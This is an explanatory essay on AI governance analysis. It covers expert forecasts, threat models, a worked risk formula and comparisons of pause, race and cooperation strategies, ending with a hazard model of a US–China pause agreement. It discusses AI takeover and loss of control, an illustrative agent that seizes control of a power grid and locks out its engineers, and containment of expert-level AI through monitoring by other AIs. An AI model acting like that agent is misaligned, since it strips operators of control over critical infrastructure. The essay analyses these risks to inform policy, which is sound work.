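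Katzke's warning about scenarios based on expert forecasts applies to Kilian and colleagues' four clusters, since any mistake the experts share will appear in all of them. Todd reviewed forecasts from the past 18 months and concluded that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser extent, AI experts had underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet fully checked the proof.

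The experts have not always been too cautious. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Moving every date earlier would therefore improve some forecasts and worsen others. It would be better to ask experts which parameter values are compatible, and then include at least one scenario outside the range they consider likely. Analysts would still depend on the experts' understanding of how the parameters are connected, but less on their ability to predict dates.

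Consulting a second set of scenarios helps only if different people produced it. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, were among the experts who advised CFG, and CFG used estimates from AI 2027 as an upper limit on computing power. If AI 2027 and CFG's scenarios include the same danger, this is weaker evidence than if two unconnected groups had thought of it.

Stories can also seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but lowers the chance that all of it comes true, as with Carlsmith's premises. A reader who finds each step convincing may not notice this.

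Kokotajlo's median date had already moved to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. *AI 2027* kept the earlier date partly because he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. The most likely year and the median can differ widely. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 45% to all later years together. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that the event happens after 2027.

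CFG gave its scenarios no likelihoods, to try to avoid arguments about probability and get readers to take each scenario seriously. This prevents readers from preparing only for the most likely scenario. But they still have to divide their time and money between the scenarios, and without probabilities they may give the most to the one they remember best. In his review of the November forecasts, Zvi worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks a plan that fails if superintelligence arrives in 2027 is bad, and that one that fails if it arrives later is equally bad.

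In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague predictions are more likely to be true than detailed ones. He defends the scenario's detail because working through it produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if any particular one is unlikely. The grading of AI 2027 supports him, since nobody could have graded its pace if it had said only that AI would improve quickly.

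A decision also rarely depends on every detail of a scenario. The exact story of OpenBrain and its stolen model will almost certainly not come true, but it is much more likely that some leading American developer will be less than a year ahead of China and unable to protect its models when AI begins to do most AI research. An analyst can remove the names and dates, keep the few parameter values that affect the decision, and estimate their probability.

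## How threat models and parameters are paired to choose interventions

With a few scenarios and a list of threat models, an analyst can compare interventions in four steps:

1. Give each scenario a probability, or at least decide that it is plausible enough to plan for.
2. Estimate how likely each threat is in each scenario if nobody intervenes.
3. For each intervention, record which step of a threat model it breaks and under what condition, then estimate all the threats again.
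4. Sort the interventions into those that lower the risk in every scenario and those that do so only in some.

The AI agent that locks engineers out of a power grid can illustrate the third step.

| Intervention | Step it breaks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Better training | The agent learns the wrong goal | Alignment is easy enough for known methods to work |
| Longer tests before release | Testers miss the wrong goal | The developer's lead is long enough to allow them |
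| Letting the agent only suggest commands | The agent gets control of equipment | The grid company keeps to the rule |
| An independent off switch | The operators cannot regain control | People can still run the grid without the agent |

The value of better training and longer tests varies across scenarios because it depends on two strategic parameters, alignment difficulty and the developer's lead. Restricting the agent to suggesting commands helps whether alignment is easy or hard and however large the developer's lead is.

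The analyst estimates all the threats again to catch side effects. For example, longer tests make a loss of control less likely but delay tools that could help defend the grid against hackers.

### Interventions that help in every scenario

Someone who distrusts all forecasts can start with interventions that help in every scenario. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* lists twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios, from Plateau to Takeoff. It also assesses how urgent each policy is, how hard it would be to carry out, and whether politicians could get it passed.

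In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine broad views of how the world could safely get through the arrival of powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of them. A larger American lead over China is less valuable in the views whose goal is to preserve a balance of power between countries.

Even cybersecurity could do harm in some circumstances. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a future in which the United States and China keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, but weak enough for each government to see what the other is doing and interfere. If either country made its projects impenetrable, the threat that restrains them both would disappear.

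An intervention that helps in every scenario may help only a little. Suppose one measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in every scenario, while another lowers it by ten points in a scenario that has a 30% chance of occurring and does nothing in the others. The second measure lowers the risk by three points on average, so it is the better choice if the government can adopt only one. Comparisons like this require a way to add up the risks.

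### A formula for total risk

The total risk under an intervention *a* is:

R(a) = Σₛ p(s) × [1 − Πᵢ (1 − r(i, a, s))]

Here p(s) is the probability of scenario *s*, and r(i, a, s) is the probability that threat *i* leads to a catastrophe in that scenario if the government chooses intervention *a*. The chance that a threat does not lead to a catastrophe is therefore 1 − r. Π multiplies these chances for all the threats, which gives the chance of avoiding every catastrophe. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one. Σ adds up the results for all the scenarios, each multiplied by p(s).

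The numbers in this example are invented. Alignment is easy in one scenario (70% likely) and hard in the other (30%). The two threats are misuse and loss of control. If the government does nothing, the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 6%, and the chance of loss of control is 3% if alignment is easy and 40% if it is hard.

The government is considering two interventions. Access limits would allow only vetted people to use the most capable AI systems. This would lower misuse to 2% but leave loss of control at 3% or 40%, because developers would still build and run the same systems. Pausing development of more capable systems would give researchers more time to solve the alignment problem. This would lower loss of control to 2% or 15% but leave misuse at 6%, because criminals could still use existing systems.

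For access limits, the calculation is:

- If alignment is easy: 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%
- If alignment is hard: 1 − (0.98 × 0.60) = 41.2%
- Total: (0.7 × 4.9%) + (0.3 × 41.2%) = 15.8%

The table gives the results for every option.

| Intervention | Risk if alignment is easy | Risk if alignment is hard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.8% | 43.6% | 19.3% |
| Access limits | 4.9% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
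| Pause | 7.9% | 20.1% | 11.5% |
| Both | 4.0% | 16.7% | 7.8% |

Doing both is best if neither intervention interferes with the other. If the government has the money or political support for only one, it should choose the pause, even though access limits are better in the more likely scenario. The pause is about 3 points worse if alignment is easy but about 21 points better if alignment is hard.

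Access limits are the better choice only if the probability that alignment is hard, *h*, is below about 12%. The two interventions are equally good at that probability, where 2.94 × (1 − *h*) = 21.1 × *h*.

### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each threat assumes that the threats are independent within a scenario, which may be false. For example, a weak regulator could make both misuse and loss of control more likely, so they would tend to occur together.

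The analyst can check whether the independence assumption affects the decision by calculating the extremes. If the less likely catastrophe only happens together with the more likely one, the risk in a scenario is the larger of the two probabilities. If the catastrophes never happen together, the risk is their sum. The total risk is then between 14.1% and 16.1% for access limits, and between 8.7% and 11.9% for the pause. The assumption doesn't affect this decision, because the highest figure for the pause is below the lowest figure for access limits.

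The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A misuse catastrophe might kill millions of people but leave humanity able to recover, while a loss of control might be permanent. The government could instead multiply the probability of each threat by its severity. Compared with access limits, the pause lowers the average chance of losing control by 8.2 points and raises the chance of misuse by 4 points. Access limits would therefore be better only if a misuse catastrophe were more than about twice as bad as a loss of control.

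Finally, the formula uses the same scenario probabilities for every intervention. This is reasonable for alignment difficulty, which depends mostly on the technology. But a pause could change the size of the leading developer's lead, so for that parameter the analyst would have to estimate p(s) separately for each intervention. Forecasts can also affect the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development.

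### Choosing without probabilities

When the government has no idea how likely it is that alignment is hard, it can use a rule that doesn't need the scenarios' probabilities.

The worst-case rule selects the intervention with the lowest worst-case risk. That risk is 41.2% under access limits and 20.1% under the pause, so the rule selects the pause.

Under the least-regret rule, the government compares each intervention with the best one available in the same scenario. The difference in risk is the regret, and the government chooses the intervention whose greatest regret is smallest. If alignment turns out to be easy, choosing the pause leaves risk 2.9 points higher than the best intervention would have. If alignment turns out to be hard, choosing access limits leaves it 21.1 points higher. This rule also favours the pause.

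The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the government has a third option of shutting down advanced AI projects everywhere by force. This could start a war, so the risk is 18% if alignment is easy and 19% if it is hard.

| Intervention | Risk if easy | Risk if hard | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | 4.9% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 22.2 points |
| Pause | 7.9% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 2.9 points |
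| Shutdown by force | 18% | 19% | 19% | 13.1 points |

The worst-case rule now favours a forced shutdown, because 19% is slightly lower than 20.1%. But with a 30% chance of hard alignment, the total risk of a forced shutdown is 18.3%, hardly better than doing nothing. The least-regret rule still favours the pause, because a forced shutdown would be a very bad choice if alignment turned out to be easy.

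Least regret is therefore the more sensible rule here, but regret depends on which options are on the list, so adding one that nobody would choose can change the order of the others. Both rules also leave out probability. They would reject access limits even if the chance that alignment is hard were one in a million, so they are suitable only when the government can't say whether a scenario is likely.

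One practical reason to concentrate on difficult scenarios, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that preparing for them often produces tools that also work in easier ones. The pause is such a tool, since it lowers the risk from 8.8% to 7.9% even if alignment is easy, but the forced shutdown raises the risk to 18% in that case.

A more thorough method is Robust Decision Making, which *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends as an alternative to relying on disputed forecasts. The analyst tests each strategy in hundreds of plausible futures and looks for the conditions that make it fail. The paper argues that current company policies control each company's own releases well but adapt poorly when the outside world changes.

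The analyst could do a small version of this for the pause by varying how well it works. If the pause lowers the chance of losing control in the hard scenario to 25% instead of 15%, it is better than access limits only when the chance of hard alignment is above 20%. If it lowers the chance of losing control only to 35%, that threshold rises to 56%. The pause is therefore worse than access limits when alignment is probably easy or when the extra time doesn't help much.

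### Which forecast would settle the choice

The calculation also shows which disagreements affect the choice. Forecasters who put the chance of hard alignment at 20% and at 80% should both prefer the pause, while one who puts it at 5% should prefer access limits. The government therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 12%.

If the government could find out for certain whether alignment is hard before choosing, it would use access limits in the easy scenario and the pause in the hard one. The average risk would then be 9.5%, compared with 11.5% if it chose the pause without knowing. An investigation would not be worthwhile if it added more than two percentage points to the risk, for instance by delaying the decision.

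The analyst can do the same for other estimates. With a 30% chance of hard alignment, the pause remains better unless the chance of misuse during it, estimated at 6%, is above about 10.5%. It also remains better as long as it lowers the chance of losing control in the hard scenario from 40% to below about 30%. Many people who disagree about the exact effect of a pause might agree on whether it would do at least that much.

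This is what Convergence Analysis means by saying that scenario planning can identify the right questions to forecast.

### Three strategies compared by timelines and alignment difficulty

Published analyses usually compare much broader strategies and use ratings instead of probabilities. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) consider three:

- **Cooperative development.** Several developers continue to build AI under national and international rules. Governments and companies use the safest systems to develop protection against dangerous ones, such as better cybersecurity and defences against pathogens.
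- **Strategic advantage.** The United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, or comes close to doing so, and tries to build aligned transformative AI before anyone else.
- **Global moratorium.** Countries agree to stop or greatly slow the development of AI above a certain level of capability until they have better safeguards.

One way to choose interventions is to identify the best strategy for each combination of timelines and alignment difficulty. The difficulty scale has ten levels. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as tools for examining how an AI system works internally. At levels 8 to 10, developers need fundamentally new approaches, or the problem has no solution. The table summarises the pattern.

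| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Stricter cooperative development, or sometimes strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

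Cooperative development needs time because governments have to pass laws, negotiate with each other and learn how to test AI systems. Defences also spread slowly because much of society has to adopt them, while an attacker can act as soon as one harmful technology works. Martin and colleagues therefore expect short timelines to favour attackers.

A single government project can react faster and keep dangerous systems out of public hands. If alignment is moderately difficult, it can also spend as much as it likes on alignment research, whereas a regulator might struggle to make competing companies spend that much. But a country that starts such a project 20 years too early would mostly provoke its rivals into a race. If alignment is very hard, winning the race would not help because the winner could not control its AI either.

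This pattern depends on the assumptions that all three strategies are possible, that the reader has no prior preference among them, that China might negotiate in good faith, and that effective rules for testing AI are possible. Someone who thinks that a national AI project would almost certainly cause a war should therefore rule it out in more cases than the table does.

Each cell also assumes that the timelines and the alignment difficulty are known. A reader objected that a moratorium is better even if there is only a modest chance that alignment is hard, because a loss of control would be so much worse than a delay. One author agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium. In the invented example, too, access limits are better in the easy scenario, but a 12% chance of the hard one is enough to make the pause the better choice.

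However, the author also replied that a failed moratorium could be very dangerous. If it slowed only the most careful developers, they would lose the chance to build defences first. Martin and colleagues consider a moratorium the least likely of the three strategies to be adopted, and cooperative development the most likely.

The choice of intervention also depends on how easily a government could reverse it. A government can move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules, but it would struggle to leave an arms race once one had begun. Ending a moratorium might also be dangerous if chips had kept improving, because developers could then make several years' worth of progress very quickly. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest cooperative development as the default when the situation is uncertain and there is enough time for it.

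There may no longer be enough time. In the 2024 analysis, "extremely short" timelines meant 2027. In the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, AI that outperforms top experts has roughly even odds of arriving by the end of 2027. Someone who accepts that forecast should give much more weight to the top row of the table, which does not include cooperative development.

### Four scenarios rated against four threats

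Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably lead to human extinction. They describe four possible responses to advanced AI and rate each against four threats: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and "bad lock-in", in which the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

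| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, including laws, institutions and ways to monitor computer chips. They then halt that development, possibly for decades. The rating for lock-in is "mid" rather than "low", and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that someone could abuse the off switch for authoritarian ends.

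The US National Project resembles strategic advantage. It keeps powerful systems away from terrorists, so the risk of misuse is low, but it involves a race for superintelligence and might give a few people control over the world. Light-Touch is close to the present, in which companies develop AI with little government interference. Barnett and Scher expect companies to release highly capable models to the public, which would help people who want to build weapons. In Threat of Sabotage, rival countries hold each other back, so AI advances more slowly, but a sabotage operation could start a war.

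What Barnett and Scher call scenarios are partly choices that governments can make, so in the formula's terms they are closer to interventions. Barnett and Scher keep the threats separate but largely assume a single scenario, in which alignment is hard. Martin and colleagues vary the scenario and combine all the threats into a single judgment about which strategy is best.

Barnett and Scher's approach makes side effects easier to see. For example, the national project has the same low rating for misuse as the halt but is worse on everything else. The table of three strategies doesn't show this kind of trade-off.

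The ratings also support some conclusions without any weights or probabilities. On all four threats, Off Switch and Halt is rated at least as good as every alternative, and Threat of Sabotage is rated at least as good as the US National Project. But the order of Light-Touch and the US National Project depends on whether the reader worries more about misuse or about war and lock-in.

### Why the two analyses disagree

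If alignment is very hard and transformative AI is less than 20 years away, Martin and colleagues also favour a moratorium. Much of their disagreement with Barnett and Scher is therefore about how likely this scenario is. Barnett and Scher list hard alignment among their basic assumptions, while Martin and colleagues consider the full range of difficulty, from very easy to impossible.

The two teams also disagree about whether protective technologies can keep up with dangerous ones, which they must do for cooperative development to work. Barnett and Scher doubt that they can, because biological weapons, for example, seem much easier to use than to defend against. If Barnett and Scher are right, cooperative development may fail even if developers have solved the alignment problem.

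Views on racing also differ. Martin and colleagues think a national project could succeed if alignment is easy or moderately difficult. Barnett and Scher assume that it doesn't matter much whether the United States or China builds superintelligence first, since either country's system would probably be misaligned and cause human extinction.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which shares an author with the comparison of three strategies, objects to a race on different grounds, arguing that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the race is over. Katzke and Futerman also think a race would increase the risks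 of losing control of superintelligence and of undermining liberal democracy.

This is a serious problem for the strategic advantage option, but it doesn't rule the option out. A rival might not realise how close the leader is, or might doubt that superintelligence would be so powerful. Martin and colleagues accept that a national project would increase the danger of war and recommend it only where they think the alternatives are worse.

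Finally, Barnett and Scher assume that a long halt is politically and technically feasible. They admit that it would be difficult to achieve and currently lacks enough political support. But they rate the dangers of a halt that actually happens, and a government deciding whether to try for one also has to consider the chance of failure.

In the invented example, suppose an attempted pause might fail, and failure would leave the risk at 19.3%, the same as if the government had done nothing. Attempting the pause would then be better than access limits only if the chance of success were above about 45%. If failure would make things worse than doing nothing, as Martin and colleagues fear, the required chance would be higher.

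Both analyses rest on their authors' judgment. Barnett and Scher describe the ratings as their own analysis, mostly derived from the general descriptions of the scenarios. Martin and colleagues present their comparison as what they believe, and Delaney and colleagues call the ratings of their nine strategic visions "subjective". A "low" or "high" rating is therefore not a measurement. Agreement between Barnett and Scher and Martin and colleagues also shouldn't count as independent evidence, because Barnett and Scher name the work of Martin and colleagues as one of the two most similar to theirs.

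The ratings are still useful because, as with Carlsmith's premises, a reader can change one and keep the rest. Barnett and Scher list their main assumptions in an appendix. If someone who thinks alignment is easy lowered all the loss-of-control ratings, the halt would still do at least as well as the alternatives on all four threats. To reject the halt, that person would also have to dispute another rating, or argue that a halt is unlikely to succeed or that its drawbacks would be too great.

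A government could also choose interventions that people with different assumptions agree on. Barnett and Scher argue that even those who doubt that AI will be misaligned should want an off switch, since the ability to monitor and stop AI projects would also help against terrorism. Building one would not commit anybody to using it. However, someone who mainly fears an authoritarian world government might consider the off switch itself a threat.

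### Theories of victory

All these comparisons measure how well a strategy prevents bad outcomes. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, another essay in the Convergence Analysis series, proposes starting from a good outcome instead. A theory of victory consists of an endgame (a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible) and a strategy for reaching it.

The essay compares this to learning chess. Beginners could study every opening trap, but it is often easier to learn one safe arrangement of the pieces and aim for it. People who work against each threat separately might also get in each other's way. For example, moving all AI development into one government project could reduce misuse but make it harder to persuade other countries to accept a moratorium.

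A good endgame must keep the risk negligible for a very long time and leave humanity free to decide what kind of future it wants. A dictatorship that used AI to prevent every other catastrophe would meet the first condition but not the second. The strategy must also be plausible and specify what people should do, which rules out hoping that AI progress will stop by itself.

The first condition is stricter than it may seem. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% chance of catastrophe every year adds up to about 63% over a century. The total over ten years is only about 10%, which might satisfy an analyst who looks only that far ahead. If the yearly risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total would stay below 10% however long humanity survived, which is a reason to prefer strategies that keep reducing the risk.

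However, a less lasting solution may be easier to achieve and could allow time to work on a better one. An analyst who insists on a permanent solution from the start would wrongly reject it.

The essay discusses three theories of victory. In a moratorium, countries permanently prevent the development of AI above some threshold. In an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, has the power to prevent an existential catastrophe. In defensive acceleration, people develop protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones and maintain that advantage.

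None of these strategies is clearly secure. Readers of the essay argued that better algorithms could eventually allow people to run dangerous AI on a home computer, so a permanent moratorium might require governments to control every computer in the world. An AI Leviathan could make one early mistake permanent. Defensive acceleration could fail if the next important discovery favoured attackers, and nobody can reliably predict which technologies will.

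All but the last of these theories have precedents in the history of nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein argued for a world government after the Second World War. Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. The world instead got nuclear deterrence, which the essay argues is not an endgame in its sense because deterrence works only as long as leaders act rationally.

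An analyst who doesn't know which theory is best can check how many theories an intervention supports. The essay suggests that greater public awareness of AI risk and more capable governance organisations might help with several. If few interventions support several theories, it may be better to concentrate on one theory or a few compatible ones.

Counting the theories of victory that an intervention helps ignores how much it helps each one, and looking for interventions that help in every scenario has the same weakness. An intervention may help three theories slightly or one greatly. The count also ignores that some theories may be more plausible than others. Convergence Analysis observes that some theories, such as building strong international regulation, can guide action in many scenarios, while others are possible only in a few, such as those where alignment is easy. A complete theory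 of victory would therefore be a set of conditional plans, such as one for easy alignment and another for hard alignment.

Analysts need threat models even when they have a theory of victory, because they have to ask how misuse, loss of control and other threats could still occur within an endgame to find out whether it is secure. But a government that relies on threat models alone can choose a series of sensible measures that don't add up to lasting safety. Analysts can use threat models to compare options for the next intervention, and theories of victory to check where a series of interventions is leading.

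### When lowering AI risk is not the only goal

Both standards, as described so far, concern existential or catastrophic risk from AI. Since AI might also reduce other existential risks, the essay on theories of victory suggests that if two theories reduce AI risk equally well, people should prefer the one that brings the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

An analyst can include this in the formula by adding the other dangers as threats. Suppose a pause would delay a medicine that would have stopped a catastrophic epidemic, but access limits would not. With the invented figures, access limits become the better choice only once the chance of the epidemic reaches nearly 5%. Some people might think a delay is that dangerous, particularly if the pause lasted for decades.

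The formula counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out other benefits. A long halt could also delay cures for common diseases and economic growth in poor countries. Barnett and Scher mention delayed benefits as a disadvantage of the halt but do not include them in their four risk ratings. A table that rates only risks therefore tends to favour stopping AI, just as one limited to benefits would favour speeding it up. The analyst should show the government both risks and benefits, even if there is no agreed way to compare a cured disease with a small change in the probability of extinction.

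Convergence Analysis adds that some AI systems might eventually be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If so, an intervention that protects humans by mistreating those systems could cause harm that measures of human safety don't include.

Two people can agree on every probability and still make different choices. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and an investor who weigh security risks and the benefits of innovation differently. People may also differ in their options, their legal and financial limits, and their attitudes to uncertain harm. The head of an AI company can pause its training, while a research funder can only pay for work that might be useful if a pause happens.

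## A worked case: an agreement to pause AI development

The earlier comparison of a pause with access limits used invented numbers, so it could not show whether a real pause would work. In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for a pause. In November, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expressed the threat and several strategic parameters as equations and calculated how long such an agreement could last.

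### What Plan A proposes

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, is a year-by-year story like AI 2027, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project simply assumes the American government makes good decisions, while every other country behaves as the project would expect, which includes cheating when that benefits them.

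In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. Instead, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race for it. China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Both countries let AI advance slowly under a shared ceiling until 2035, when they pause at systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. They restart in 2040, but would have extended the pause if researchers had not yet solved the alignment problem.

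Axios' *First look* lists the threats that the plan addresses: loss of control, the concentration of AI power in a few companies or countries, mass unemployment, and governments with too little time to make policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave four principles for dealing with them in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise:

- **Buy time.** Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence, which a race would not allow.
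- **Publish all AI research.** Companies would keep their trained models private but reveal how they trained them, so outsiders could spot unsafe shortcuts and see what values each system had learned.
- **Spread access.** Other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders, so no small group would control the best systems alone.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal broke down, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed, so that nobody could use them to race.

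The plan does not prevent unemployment. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the state pays everyone a dividend from an economy that roughly doubles each year.

The pause also does not depend on trusting the expert-level systems. They work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers use the expert-level systems to work on alignment during the pause. Alexander thinks these precautions could contain a system at the level of a top human expert but not a superintelligence, so development pauses at the expert level.

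### How the two countries would check each other

Neither government would have to trust the other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could watch the factories and ensure new chips went to licensed buyers. Sales records and the size of the largest data centres would help them find older chips. Both countries would then move their chips to sites the other could inspect, with equipment that shows how the chips are being used. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

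The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5% for a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan does not propose a much longer pause. Another is that treaties break down. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades. Better chips and algorithms would also make inspection harder over time, and a permanent moratorium would face the same problem.

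### The authors' own odds

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. According to Lawfare's description of a later podcast with him, he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a month later, uses a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover as an example of the risk at full speed. If that were the risk without Plan A, a 20% chance of adoption would lower the overall risk only to 63% (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 75%), and a 5% chance would lower it to 72%. Someone with no influence over the two governments should therefore prepare mainly for a world without the deal. For the governments themselves, the relevant comparison is closer to 15% with the deal against 75% without it.

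### The threat as an equation

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between two milestones: the automated coder, and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. The danger at any moment is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S)

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per month of a catastrophe or a loss of control, given that neither has happened yet. It has two sources. The term h(F) is the danger of having systems of capability *F* in use at all. The term k(F)Ḟ is the danger of moving to more capable systems that nobody understands yet, where Ḟ is how fast capability is rising. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each extra unit divides both dangers by about 2.7.

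During a pause, Ḟ is zero, so the second danger disappears. The first danger continues but shrinks as researchers learn more, and what they learn also makes every later stage safer.

Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is lower than the cumulative hazard *H* because the hazard at any time applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In Gan's main case, development at full speed has an *H* of ln 4, about 1.39, so the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−ln 4), or 25%, and the probability of suffering one is 75%.

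Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project and adjusted the equation to produce it, rather than deriving it from evidence. The table lists the sources of the main inputs.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the two milestones at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project, as an example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project, as an example |
| Chance of catastrophe with limits on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project, as an example |
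| Distance between leader and rival | 6 months | Within the AI Futures Project's estimate of 4–8 months |
| Time the rival needs to catch up if the leader stops | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Speed at which the rival gains safety knowledge | Half the leader's | Gan's assumption |

The 40% figure determines how much a pause helps in the model. Gan set the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause, with computing power held fixed, would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. At that rate, a year of ordinary safety research multiplies all later hazards by about 0.36. The model's result that pauses greatly reduce risk therefore partly reflects the AI Futures Project's judgment.

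In the model, a rival that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up because it relies heavily on ideas that spread from the leading country. These ideas account for about 81% of its initial progress, but they run out as the rival gets closer, so it has to close the last part of the gap through its own research.

### When only one country slows down

The United States could use those 12 months to pause alone. Gan compares this with other policies, assuming that China, or any other rival, continues at full speed. He also considers two assumptions about what happens once one country reaches the second milestone. In the first, the danger ends for everyone, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the world. In the second, the other country keeps going and can still cause a catastrophe.

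| Policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader may use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
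| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the first assumption, two domestic rules make the world less safe than an open race. The risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems, from 75% to 65% if there is no rival. But it slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous. The rival nearly catches up and spends those extra months with highly capable systems and less safety knowledge. The rival's share of the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

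This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice on domestic regulation. The group considers a ceiling on risk the best rule if regulators can carry it out well, because it would slow development late, when extra time is most useful. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from them, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to win. Gan's model already includes the first effect. The option to speed up again does not address Gan's concern, because the leader stays ahead under the ceiling and the added danger comes from a rival close behind. The group's simpler proposal, which reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, does much better in the model.

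All these results depend on the assumption that the first arrival makes the world safe, which matters more than any other assumption in the table. As the last column shows, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% risk if the assumption holds and a 79% risk if it does not. Gan explicitly calls it an assumption, not a result.

### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

A joint pause can last longer than 12 months because neither country falls behind, but each may be tempted to continue development in secret. Gan asks when both would prefer to comply with the agreement.

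This example assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to control of the world's strategic position, which the two countries share equally unless one gets ahead. If both pause, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and the delay subtracts 0.2, so each receives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40% and development subtracts 0.8, so each receives 1.0. A country that breaks the agreement without being caught in time receives 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts development, both race, and each receives 1.0.

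Cheating stops being worthwhile once a country has about a 32% chance of being caught before it catches up, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5. If catching up takes six months instead of 12, inspectors must be twice as likely to find the violation in any given month. That requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the number of months available.

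Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring with a burden greater than that. The burden reaches this limit when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months.

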